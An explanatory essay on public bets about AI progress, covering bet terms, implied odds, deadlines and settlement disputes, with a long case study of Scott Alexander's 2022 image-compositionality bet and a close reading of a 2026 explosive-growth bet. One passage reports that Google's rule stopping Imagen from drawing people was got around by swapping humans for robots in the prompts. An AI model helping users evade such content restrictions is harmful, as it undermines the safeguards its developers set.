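# Settling public bets on AI progress fairly

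## What a public bet on AI progress consists of

A public bet on AI progress is an agreement between people who disagree about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or will have done to the economy, by some future date. Each side names what it will pay if it is wrong, and both publish the terms. In an early example from 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test (converse well enough for a human judge to take it for a person) by 2029. The Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* gives the stake as $20,000. Stakes in later bets range from reputation alone to $240,000 on one side. As the date approaches, the parties' disagreement often shifts from AI itself to whether someone has already won.

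### The parts of a bet

In May 2025 Remmelt, a critic of the AI companies who posts under that one name, bet the trader Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Abramovitch agreed to pay $25,000 if it crashed, and Remmelt agreed to pay $5,000 if it didn't (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*).

The proposition is the statement about the world that the two parties bet on. "The AI market crashes" would be too vague, because one party might count a slump in share prices as a crash and the other might not. So they wrote down three conditions and agreed that meeting any two would count as a crash: OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has annual revenue below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026; its rival Anthropic has annual revenue below $400 million in either year; and Nvidia, which sells the chips, has data-centre revenue below $8.5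 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Turning a disputed idea into a test with a definite result is called operationalisation. The revenue figures are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the parties disagree about.

A bet also needs a date and a source of evidence. Remmelt and Abramovitch picked these companies partly because they took the revenue figures to be public and verifiable, but the figures were a little less so than they assumed. In 2026, a commenter on their post used a newspaper's figure for annualised revenue and some rough estimates to argue that the companies had easily cleared the thresholds. The margin was so wide that the weakness of this evidence hardly mattered, but it would have mattered in a closer case.

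The next part is the judge, which is the person, panel or body whose decision settles a disagreement about the result. The crash bet names no judge, which works as long as the two counterparties keep agreeing.

The stakes have to be held somewhere until the bet is settled. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk says he mostly just confirms a bet over email and trusts the other person to pay. He suggests a shared investment account for larger sums or less trust, and the Long Now Foundation's Long Bets service where trust is very low. The last part of a bet is the record, a dated public text that either side can point to later. For the crash bet, this is the forum post and the comments under it.

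The Long Now Foundation, in *The Rules of Long Bets*, requires more than Remmelt and Abramovitch supplied. Bettors use their real names, pay at least $200 each on the day they bet, and name a charity to receive the winnings. The foundation keeps the bet online permanently and decides who won unless both bettors are alive and agree. Each bettor must also publish an argument for expecting to be right, which lets later readers check whether the winner won for the reason given or got lucky.

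### Why people bet in public

Someone who bets in public has to make a claim that can be checked, and loses money if it turns out to be wrong. Most forecasters risk no money on their predictions. When Long Bets launched in 2002, Wired magazine observed that people tend to remember only the tiny fraction of predictions that came true, usually because the people who made them want the credit.

The economist Alex Tabarrok gave the best-known version of this argument in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). A bet costs an insincere talker more than a sincere one, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. Tabarrok was defending the election forecaster Nate Silver, whose offer to bet a critic had upset the public editor of the New York Times because she worried it would make him look partisan. Tabarrok replied that Silver's model then gave Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to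 1, and that at those odds Silver should be happy to take either side of a modest bet, even if a coin toss decided which side he took.

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the economy would stay basically normal for three years. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes deBoer's explanation that terms such as AGI (artificial general intelligence) have no scientific definition and let people move the goalposts endlessly, whereas unemployment and GDP are more or less objective.

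Tabarrok's co-blogger Tyler Cowen dislikes the practice. He fears that an expectation to bet would become a tax on ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan answers, in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that it taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under constructive criticism. Overcoming Bias' *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* quotes another of Cowen's points, that science, journalism and corporate innovation have long succeeded mostly without small personal bets. After losing a bet on unemployment to Caplan, Cowen also complained that betting puts the victor in a celebratory mood and lowers the quality of the conversation. Caplan mainly wants to rank forecasters by accuracy, which doesn't require better conversation. But Cowen's complaint matters to anyone who hopes that a bet will settle an argument about AI.

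### Bets, markets and scored forecasts

In a prediction market, many traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is a running estimate of the event's probability. A trader can sell at any time and doesn't need a particular person to take the other side. For example, Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* is a play-money market on deBoer's offer, which its creator set up as if deBoer and Alexander had agreed to the original conditions. In February 2026 traders put deBoer's chance of winning at 61%. A two-person bet has no such price, and neither party can get out without the other's consent. Settling it depends on what the two people meant and whether they still agree about that years later.

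With scored forecasts, each entrant states a probability for every question and a formula scores the answers, so there is no counterparty. Under the common Brier rule, the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If an event happens, a forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 40% gets 0.36. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports the results of one such contest with 2,975 participants. Entrants answer the organiser's questions, whereas two bettors have to negotiate their own.

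### What the odds say about belief

Suppose someone stakes *a* to win *b*, and thinks they will win with probability *p*. On average, they expect to gain *pb* from winning and lose (1 − *p*)*a* from losing. These amounts are equal at the break-even probability, *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the bettor expects to profit only if *p* is higher than that.

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the side expecting explosive growth staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of that growth is 60,000/300,000, or 20%. The terms call this the "implied probability". The phrase is standard but slightly misleading, because the side betting on growth should think the chance is higher than 20% and the other side should think it is lower. Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), judged that neither side was bluffing.

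When the stakes are lopsided, readers can learn much more about one party's beliefs than about the other's. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage staked $20,000 to win $2,000 from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so he needs to be very confident. Marcus needs only about a 9% chance, so he could accept the same stakes whether he privately put his chances at 10% or 99%. Marcus and Brundage later added a note to *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

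Both men in the crash bet stated their beliefs, so the bound can be checked against those beliefs. Remmelt's break-even probability was 5,000/30,000, or 16.7%. He put the chance of a crash, as the two had defined it, at roughly 25%, and Abramovitch put it at roughly 4%, so neither estimate was close to break-even. By their own estimates, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 on average and Abramovitch expected to gain $3,800.

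Even the bound can fail. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to about one in eight, at which he loses $1,250 on average, but he stuck to the bet because he had given his word. He had also described the bet as a hedge, because if the market crashed, he wanted money then to fund organising against weakened AI companies. A person who values money more in one outcome than in the other can sensibly accept odds at which they lose money on average.

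The length of a bet also affects how confident a bettor must be to break even. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* works through a ten-year bet on Long Bets, which allows only even odds. Each side stakes $1,000, and investments grow at 7% a year. The winner's charity gets both stakes plus half the investment income, about $2,967. Without the bet, the same $1,000 in an ordinary charitable fund would have grown to about $1,967. A bettor therefore needs a 66% chance of winning (1,967/2,967) to break even, rather than the 50% that even odds suggest. Bettors who keep their money until settlement avoid most of this cost, but they then rely on each other to pay.

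### What an onlooker should learn from the result

Say one side gave an event a 90% chance, the other gave it 40%, and it happens. The first view made the event 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely as the second did, so an onlooker should multiply the odds on the first side's view by 2.25. Somebody who began undecided between the two moves from 50% to about 69%. Somebody who began at 20% moves to 36%, and still thinks the loser is probably right about AI. This is modest evidence. (Had the event failed to happen, the ratio would have been 0.6/0.1, a factor of 6 in favour of the second side. Confident people lose more when they are wrong.)

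An onlooker can tell from stakes of $5,000 against $25,000 which way to update, but needs the bettors' stated probabilities to calculate how far. Remmelt published a 25% probability of a crash and Abramovitch published 4%. Given those figures, a crash would have multiplied the odds on Remmelt's view by about 6, while no crash multiplies the odds on Abramovitch's by only 1.28.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, made a bet that consisted only of their probabilities. They bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, which is a doubling of the odds, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would earn about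 an eighth of a bit if none did. An AI did win gold, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won the bet, people should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought this was far too strong, given how little time either had spent on the question, and suggested a factor nearer 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to compare the two men's whole models of AI. His original post had already listed things a gold medal would provide little evidence about, including whether AI progress is continuous in crowded fields.

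The proposition in the crash bet was even further from the actual disagreement, and Remmelt could lose the bet even if he was right about nearly everything he believed. He expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly in investment, with subscription revenue holding up, but he bet on revenue by the end of 2026. He had asked for investment measures, and Abramovitch had resisted those that interest rates or tariffs could move, so they compromised.

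Caplan accepts that a single bet usually proves little. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, he relies on betting records instead, and cites his own 14 wins out of 14. Five independent results that each multiply the odds by 2.25 would together multiply them by about 58. But bets on AI mostly depend on the same underlying pace of progress, so five wins in two years may provide little more evidence than one.

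### Two kinds of deadline

In a by-deadline bet, one side wins as soon as an event happens, provided it happens by a set date. Kurzweil wins on the day a computer passes the Turing test, while Kapor has to wait until 2029. The side betting against the event can win early only if the event becomes impossible before the deadline. Abramovitch asked for payment before the end of 2026, arguing that the companies had already earned too much for two of the three crash conditions to be met.

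A bet that something will happen by a deadline also gives one side repeated attempts. Christiano worried about this in the olympiad bet, where an AI had four contests in which it might get an easy set of problems. If the chance of an easy set were 5% each year, independently, the chance of at least one in four years would be 18.5%.

A test-date bet is settled by how things stand, or by a test that someone carries out, on a stated date. In the best-known example, which Gwern lists with its full wording, the investor Warren Buffett bet that the S&P 500 would beat a portfolio of funds of hedge funds over the ten years ending on 31 December 2017. However far ahead one party is, they can't win early unless the other concedes. The losing party can do so at any time, as Buffett's opponent, Ted Seides, did in May 2017.

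DeBoer's offer combines conditions checked on a final date with a condition he could fail earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten, the winner collects on 14 February 2029, and most of the conditions concern that day. Unemployment could reach 25% in 2027, and deBoer could still win if it were back at 18% by then. But *zeshen's Shortform* also quotes a condition that productivity growth must not exceed 8% in any individual year, so one year above 8% would lose him the bet even if the payment date were still to come.

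### Where settlement goes wrong

The wording of a bet can cause confusion. Christiano and Yudkowsky had at different times talked about "the end of 2025" and about an AI built before the 2025 olympiad, which are different deadlines. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion. People can also disagree about whether the evidence satisfies the bet. When an OpenAI researcher announced a gold-level result in July 2025, one reader thought it did not yet meet the bet's standards, and another thought it showed the capability Yudkowsky had predicted.

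A bet may have no judge, or its judge may not exist yet. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) left the detailed procedure to a committee that he and Kapor had yet to set up. Parties also change the terms after agreeing to them, as Marcus and Brundage did when they made a mathematics task easier. And people announce victory too soon. Even Kurzweil, who stands to win if a machine passes the Turing test, has complained of an era of "premature announcements" that a machine had already passed.

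## How the 2022 image-generation bet was claimed, retracted and won

In September 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander announced that he had won a three-year bet in three months. He withdrew the claim in October and won the bet properly in June 2025. The stake was only $100. Over those three years, Alexander and several others scored AI pictures against the same five descriptions and explained their scores, so their disagreements are unusually easy to see.

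### The terms of June 2022

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had been trying to get OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, to design stained-glass windows. It usually drew the things he asked for but combined them wrongly. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to arrange parts into a whole as a description specifies. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, probably within months. A commenter called Vitor thought that was naive, because DALL-E had no internal model of the world in his view, and truly solving the problem looked "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a general intelligence. Vitor offered to bet on it.

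Alexander was confident because earlier failures of language models had gone away. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he took nine prompts that the language model GPT-2 had failed when Gary Marcus tried them, and ran them on a recent version of its successor, GPT-3. He counted five to seven right answers, depending on how strictly he graded. The recent version also scored four and a half on six more prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-3 itself. As Alexander said, Marcus might still be right about intelligence, but specific failures didn't seem to last more than a year or two.

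His first offer to Vitor was $100 that an AI would draw the raven picture at some time before 2025. Vitor wanted a day or two to think about whether this addressed "the core issue", then asked for three successes out of five, on similarly complex prompts from different domains. Alexander wrote out five:

1. stained glass showing a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its beak;
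2. an oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat;
3. digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick;
5. pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025 they would give these to the best image model then available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge, with someone called Cassander as backup. If they couldn't get access to the best model, they would look at its public demonstrations, and the loser would pay only if both agreed that one of them was obviously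 right.

Alexander first offered a by-deadline bet, which he could have won on any day before 2025. The final terms made it a test-date bet.

The scoring rule was strict about detail but required only one correct image in ten. A model that got a prompt right only once in every 15 images would still have a 1 − (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50%, chance of passing it. The wording was also ambiguous in places. One reader asked whether a picture would count if the man wore the top hat or if the child had the tail, since the grammar allows both, and the terms don't cover this.

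### The September claim

Alexander tried the prompts on newer models as soon as he got access. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 0/5 each, and two Google models, PARTI and Imagen, 2/5 and 3/5. He thought Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the farmer right. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, before the bet, but Alexander needed three months to persuade someone there to run his prompts. So by his scoring, AI had probably been good enough before he and Vitor made the bet.

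The test date was still more than two and a half years away. Alexander's post quotes the terms, including the June 2025 date, but describes the bet as being about whether AI could do this "by 2025", which fits his first offer better than the final one. In his defence, a clean pass in 2022 would have made his eventual win very likely, because he could choose the model in 2025 and image models were improving. Vitor might reasonably have conceded then, but the terms did not let Alexander collect early without Vitor's consent.

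He also scored the pictures himself, and he did so inconsistently. He rejected DALL-E 2's farmer in front of a cathedral because the prompt said "in", but accepted Imagen's robot with a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer". He did keep strictly to the limit of ten images, even when it hurt his case. He left PARTI at 2/5, although its eleventh image got a third prompt right and would have given it 3/5 as well. The inconsistency looks to me like ordinary partiality in someone trying to be honest, and it was enough to change the result.

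The robot was there because Google's safety rules stopped Imagen from drawing people. Alexander wrote that "we got around this" by replacing all the humans in the prompts with robots. He then argued that asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw, and that Imagen would have drawn a plain farmer just as well as it had drawn a robot. That may be true, but he was crediting Imagen with a picture it had never produced. The swap could also have made other prompts easier, such as one set in a factory, where robots are common.

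Alexander's posts don't establish whether Vitor agreed to the robots. The June terms don't mention them, and in September Alexander called the robot requirement "not-in-the-original-bet". The "we" who got around the problem could be Alexander and the people he had just thanked for helping him run the prompts. Three years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he quoted the terms and then immediately wrote that "we agreed that robots could stand in for humans", which reads as though Vitor was part of the agreement. The two accounts could both be accurate if Vitor consented between June and September, but neither post quotes Vitor on the point or says when the agreement took place.

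Gwern's job was to settle any disagreement between the two bettors. The September post contains no ruling from Gwern and no opinion from Vitor about the pictures, so Alexander announced a win before finding out whether Vitor disagreed.

### What Surge's raters saw

Many of Alexander's commenters thought Imagen had not got the pictures right. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI pays people to label data and rate the output of AI models, offered a larger sample of opinion. Ten of his raters looked at each picture beside its prompt and judged whether it was accurate. (Surge's article gives the stake as $3,000, without a source. The June terms have $100, and so does Alexander's request for payment in 2025, so $100 is right.)

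Nine of the ten raters accepted the best cat picture, and seven accepted each of two others. Raters objected that a picture didn't look much like an oil painting or a factory, or that the robot wasn't looking at the cat.

The raters split five to five on the llama. Imagen had put a round object near the llama's tail. Some raters took it for a globe, and some weren't sure whether it was attached to the llama or held by the robot. Another picture clearly showed a bell, but it was on the llama's rump. No rater thought any of the robots in the last set looked like a farmer or were inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red.

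Surge also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody guessed a farmer or a cathedral. This is weaker evidence than the ratings, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. Nobody mentioned a factory when guessing the cat prompt either, yet nine out of ten raters accepted that picture. The guesses about the llama are more telling, because people noticed a bell but put it around the llama's neck or hanging from its snout, not where the prompt had specified.

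In another comparison, 20 raters saw Imagen's and DALL-E's pictures for the same robot prompts side by side, without knowing which model had drawn which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E on two. One of those two was the farmer prompt, where the raters slightly preferred DALL-E even though Alexander had counted the prompt towards Imagen's win and given DALL-E zero.

Chen concluded that only the cat had clearly passed and that the bet should remain on. His raters applied a looser rule than the one in the bet, because a majority can accept a picture that isn't "correct in every particular". On the strictest reading, the one rater who saw neither an oil painting nor a factory might have been enough to fail the cat. Alexander hadn't won under either rule, because he needed three prompts and had at most two, counting the llama.

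The bettors had not appointed Surge, and the company was advertising its services, but it had no obvious reason to want this answer. Chen described himself as an AI optimist who expected models to get all five prompts right soon, and he offered to raise the stakes if Alexander wanted to continue.

### The retraction

Alexander accepted the survey's result. On 8 October 2022 he added an entry to *Mistakes*, Astral Codex Ten's public list of his significant errors, saying that he had relied on his own interpretation of the pictures and was retracting his claim to have won. In one of the blog's regular open threads, he also told readers that most people thought one or two pictures matched, where he had claimed three, and apologised to "Vitor and others". The archive page *Edwin Chen* reproduces that notice.

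Both statements are about the pictures. Alexander didn't say that he had also claimed the win early, that using robots might have needed Vitor's consent, or that Gwern should have ruled. In the open thread he wrote that he guessed the bet was still on and that he would return to it "in or before 2025", so he seems to have still thought he could win before June 2025. He quoted no reply from Vitor.

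### January 2024

Meanwhile, forecasters had started predicting whether Alexander would win, and he included the question in his prediction contest for 2023. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", and its 85 forecasters put the probability at 90%. Alexander reports a lower figure of 62% from prediction markets. Both groups were predicting how strict Chen would be, though he was not the judge named in the bet.

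*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports another test, in which Surge AI generated a full ten pictures per prompt with each model and five raters judged them. All 50 Midjourney pictures failed. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat, with nine good pictures out of ten, and on the farmer, with two out of ten. It never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

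The remaining prompt was the fox, where DALL-E 3 came within one image of winning. Chen admitted that his decision on two of the images might be controversial, so he asked people who write image prompts for a living to describe them. In one, they saw a fox wearing red lipstick, but it was floating in front of the astronaut, who wasn't holding it. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but they described a cherry or a tongue at its mouth and no lipstick. If the raters had been a little more generous about either image, DALL-E 3 would have had its third prompt.

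Many traders were furious. One wrote, "Are you kidding me?" and another called Chen an asshole. I can see why people would resent losing over whether a fox is floating or held. But "correct in every particular" is a strict standard, and Chen had shown in 2022 that he took it seriously. Checking the descriptions with people who hadn't seen the prompt was also more than most judges would do. Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025.

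Alexander reported the verdict in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311*, saying that the image generators weren't quite there. He described the bet as one he had made "last year" about what AI would do "before 2025", but he had made it in 2022, and the test was due in June 2025. The errors did no harm, since he was reporting that he hadn't won, but they show that even one of the two bettors remembered the terms only roughly.

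### The test in June 2025

By December 2024 Alexander could have claimed victory again. He scored pictures from Google's Imagen 3 at 3/5, the same total he had announced as a win in 2022. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about the same time, gave the model 4/5 based on only four pictures per prompt. The post counted the fox as a success, but Alexander thought the fox in his own set still had no lipstick. He tried to reach Chen for a decision, got no answer, and let the bet run its full length. His account doesn't mention asking Gwern, the judge the bettors had chosen, at this stage.

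Scored prompt by prompt, the sets look like this:

| Pictures | Scorer | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Alexander | no | no | no | no | no | 0/5 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3/5 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Surge AI | no | yes | split 5–5 | no | no | 1/5 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge AI | no | yes | no | no | yes | 2/5 |
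| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3/5 |
| ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5/5 |

Both times Alexander scored a model at 3/5, the three images that passed were the cat, the llama and the farmer. He needed all three to win, so one disputed bell or basketball was enough to make him lose the bet.

A reader generated the final set of pictures with ChatGPT 4o on 1 June 2025, the date set in the terms. According to Astral Codex Ten, all five prompts came out right on the first try, which was more than the bet required. DALL-E 3 could already draw people, and Alexander reports no substitutions in the 2025 prompts, so the earlier question about robots did not affect the result. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won".

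Even then, Gwern had to decide whether the basketball was red. The whole picture had a yellow tint, and Gwern was willing to call the ball red after allowing for it. If Gwern had decided otherwise, Alexander would still have had four prompts out of five. The question of colour came up again after the bet was over. Alexander had asked 4o for a harder picture that also included a red basketball, and in the comments at Astral Codex Ten one reader argued that even the standard basketball colour, which they would usually call orange, could reasonably count as red. Another sampled the ball's pixels and found about five times as much red as green, compared with about two and a half times as much on an orange fox in the same picture.

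Alexander announced the result in a July 2025 post, which he ended by asking Vitor to email him about the $100. He did not quote Vitor, so the post does not show whether Vitor accepted the loss or paid.

The public argument was with Marcus, who had not been a party to the bet. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won on the specifics, but objected to the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered compositionality. In the comments on Alexander's post, Marcus complained that Alexander had gone after "a rando" while appearing to answer Marcus's own criticisms. Another commenter replied that Alexander and Vitor had agreed on a bet that captured their disagreement, and that Alexander had been right. I think that reply is fair about the bet itself.

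Marcus also argued that publicly known examples make a poor test of general ability because a company can train on them. The five prompts had been on a popular blog for three years. Nobody in the exchange showed that OpenAI had trained on them, and when a reader gave ChatGPT slightly altered versions of Marcus's own 2022 examples, it did well on those too. But it got some of Marcus's newer examples wrong, including a woman writing with her left hand while her watch showed 3:20. It also failed Alexander's harder prompt, which described a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder. Commenters pointed out that the shoulder under the raven wasn't properly attached to the fox.

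## Writing terms that can be settled

Alexander and Vitor agreed on five prompts, a date and a scoring rule, but Gwern still had to decide whether a basketball was red. Decision analysts can find such gaps before anyone agrees to the terms by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but can't ask the parties what they meant. If the clairvoyant could name the winner, the terms are clear. If not, the terms should answer whatever question the clairvoyant would need to ask.

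### The clarity test

An early written test for clear terms comes from SRI International, a Californian research institute whose analysts interviewed experts and turned their judgements into probabilities. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978) told interviewers to define a quantity so clearly that a clairvoyant could give its value as a single number without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. They rewrote it as the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange, which still doesn't specify the kind of wheat.

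The decision analyst Ronald Howard called this the clarity test in *Decision Analysis* (1988). His clairvoyant could read every future newspaper and every instrument, but Howard later taught that the clairvoyant has no judgement. Bets on AI often fail the test because their terms require judgement. For example, the clairvoyant could count the animals in a picture, but couldn't say whether the picture was "correct in every particular".

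Take the claim "AI will be creative by 2028". The clairvoyant doesn't know what counts as AI, what counts as creative, or whether "by 2028" includes 2028. "An AI will win a literary prize by 31 December 2028" is better, but it raises new questions. Would a school's prize count? What if a person chose the best of 500 drafts and rewrote the ending, or the judges took the prize back when they learned how the story was written? The parties could answer these one at a time, but they would have more control if they ran a test of their own:

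> On 1 November 2028, the party betting on AI chooses any model on sale to the public and gives it the ten story prompts printed below, once each. Ten people who have published fiction in one of the magazines listed below each write a story from a different one of these prompts, for $300. Every story must be 1,000 to 2,000 words long, and nobody may edit it. A named survey company recruits a hundred readers. Each reads two of the ten pairs, without knowing which story is the AI's, and votes for the more original story in each pair. If a story is the wrong length, its votes go to the other story in the pair. The party betting on AI wins if the AI's stories get more than 100 of the 200 votes. The parties share the costs, and the bet is void if the votes aren't in by 31 January 2029.

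The clairvoyant can now answer with a number, such as 113, because the readers judge originality and the clairvoyant only counts their votes. The terms still have at least one gap, since both stories in a pair could be the wrong length. Naming a judge, such as Gwern, also gives the clairvoyant a definite answer and takes less work, because the judge's verdict is a future fact too. But then the bettors are partly forecasting the judge, like the traders who had to guess how strict Edwin Chen would be.

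A bet can also pass the test but measure the wrong thing. For example, 113 votes won't change the mind of someone who thinks AI only recombines what it has read.

### The growth bet of August 2026

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that American economic growth would become explosive by the end of 2033. The parties worked out the terms on X over about two days, then collected them in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. The document is instructive because nearly every clause prevents a particular dispute.

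"15% growth" could mean several things. American headlines usually give growth at an annualised rate, so a rise in output of only about 3.6% in one quarter would be reported as 15%. The bettors avoided this by comparing each quarter with quarters at least a year earlier. They also named the series, the quarterly, seasonally adjusted figure for real GDP per capita from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so nobody can later argue for total GDP, a different price index or a private estimate. If AI makes many things free, the fast-growth side may complain that official statistics miss the benefit, but the BEA figure will still settle the bet.

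The threshold is 15% above the previous peak. If *y*(*Q*) is real GDP per capita in quarter *Q*, the fast-growth side needs

*y*(*Q*) ÷ (the highest *y* in any quarter up to *Q* − 4) ≥ 1.15

for some quarter up to the end of 2033. This rules out a rebound from a recession. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 and is back at 98 a year later. That is growth of 15.3% over the year, but output is still 2% below its peak, so it doesn't count. The peak can't be lower than the figure for a year earlier, so this rule is never easier to meet than ordinary year-on-year growth.

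Moll posted the peak rule, which protects his side. MacAskill posted a clause to protect his own side, under which only human beings count toward the population figure. Without it, GDP per capita could fall during a boom if official statisticians started counting AI systems as people. This seems unlikely by 2033, but the clause was easy to add.

Despite the document's title, no clause requires AI to have caused the growth. I think the bettors were right to leave this out, because even someone with every statistic in the world might not know how much of a boom to credit to AI.

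Under the timing clauses, the fast-growth side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, so the losers can't delay settlement to see whether the boom lasts. The other side wins if there is still no such quarter when BEA first publishes its figure for the last quarter of 2033, which should be in early 2034. This settles what "by the end of 2033" means, since the last data for 2033 arrive in 2034.

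BEA normally publishes three estimates for each quarter, about a month apart, and revises them again in later years. When a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties go by the third estimate. Once they have settled, no revision reopens the bet. Some hypothetical figures show how these rules interact:

| Growth over the previous peak, as published | Result |
|---|---|
| First estimate 16.0%, third estimate 14.8% | The fast-growth side wins on the first estimate and keeps the win |
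| First estimate 15.3%, third estimate 14.9% | No win |
| First estimate 14.8%, third estimate 15.1% | The fast-growth side wins on the third estimate |
| Third estimate 14.9%, revised a year later to 15.2% | No win, because the third estimate still decides |
| Third estimate 14.9%, revised a year later to 15.8% | Unclear |

In the last case, the fast-growth side could point out that the terms say "any BEA release" and that one now shows a qualifying quarter, well outside the range for close calls. The other side could reply that the quarter was a close call and had already been decided by the third estimate. The wording allows both readings. The case is unlikely, but the parties could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the terms.

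The bettors index the stakes to consumer prices, so that inflation between 2026 and 2034 doesn't reduce their real value. If prices rose by 3% a year, the fast-growth side's $60,000 would become about $75,000. They also split the bet into three separate pairs: MacAskill against Moll, Albanie against Ho, and Cohen against Ho. Nobody is liable if an ally fails to pay. No third party holds the stakes in escrow. The parties call the bet an honour commitment backed by reputation, which stops anyone from demanding a deposit later but leaves Albanie and Cohen relying on Ho for $200,000.

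The largest gap in the terms is that the parties haven't chosen a judge. A neutral arbiter will decide if the result is disputed or ambiguous, for example because BEA abandons the series, but the parties have left the choice of arbiter until later. By then each side will know which ruling it needs, and can object to anyone who seems likely to rule against it. The terms have no method for breaking that deadlock.

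Missing data are a common problem even with careful questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that the forecasting platform Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. They also had AI agents write and filter 1,499 new questions, and an expert checked 100 of these after their deadlines. The expert annulled three, all because the data were unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Those questions had deadlines at most about three months away, while the growth bet depends on a US government series for more than seven years. The bettors did not name an arbiter, or someone to appoint one, though they could have done so in one more post on X.

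### When the measure misses the disagreement

Marcus Abramovitch thought most of Remmelt's 4% chance of winning the crash bet came from accidents at single companies, such as fraud or internal turmoil, which had little to do with their disagreement. He could therefore owe $25,000 even if he was right that customers would keep paying for AI.

This is less likely than he suggests, because two of the three revenue conditions must be met and one company's collapse meets only one. Suppose each of the three companies independently had a 5% chance of an accident big enough to push its revenue below the threshold. The chance of at least two such accidents would be 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. For that figure to reach 4%, each company would need about a 12% chance of such an accident. The companies aren't independent, though. AI companies' spending supports demand for Nvidia's chips, so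 a collapse at OpenAI could hurt Nvidia too.

Remmelt had the opposite problem, since he expected the crash to come through investment and had to bet on revenue. In the comments under their post, he and Abramovitch looked for a better measure. Remmelt suggested a threshold for the money that OpenAI or Anthropic raised in its next funding round, but Abramovitch pointed out that a company could trigger this with a small top-up round. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Remmelt worried that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless they had to.

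Abramovitch favoured using the share of AI companies among the start-ups that the investor Y Combinator accepts. Abramovitch thought this share would change before a crash, because Y Combinator's staff would notice a shift early. Remmelt thought it would change only afterwards, because Y Combinator was so close to the centre of the hype that it would be the last to pull back.

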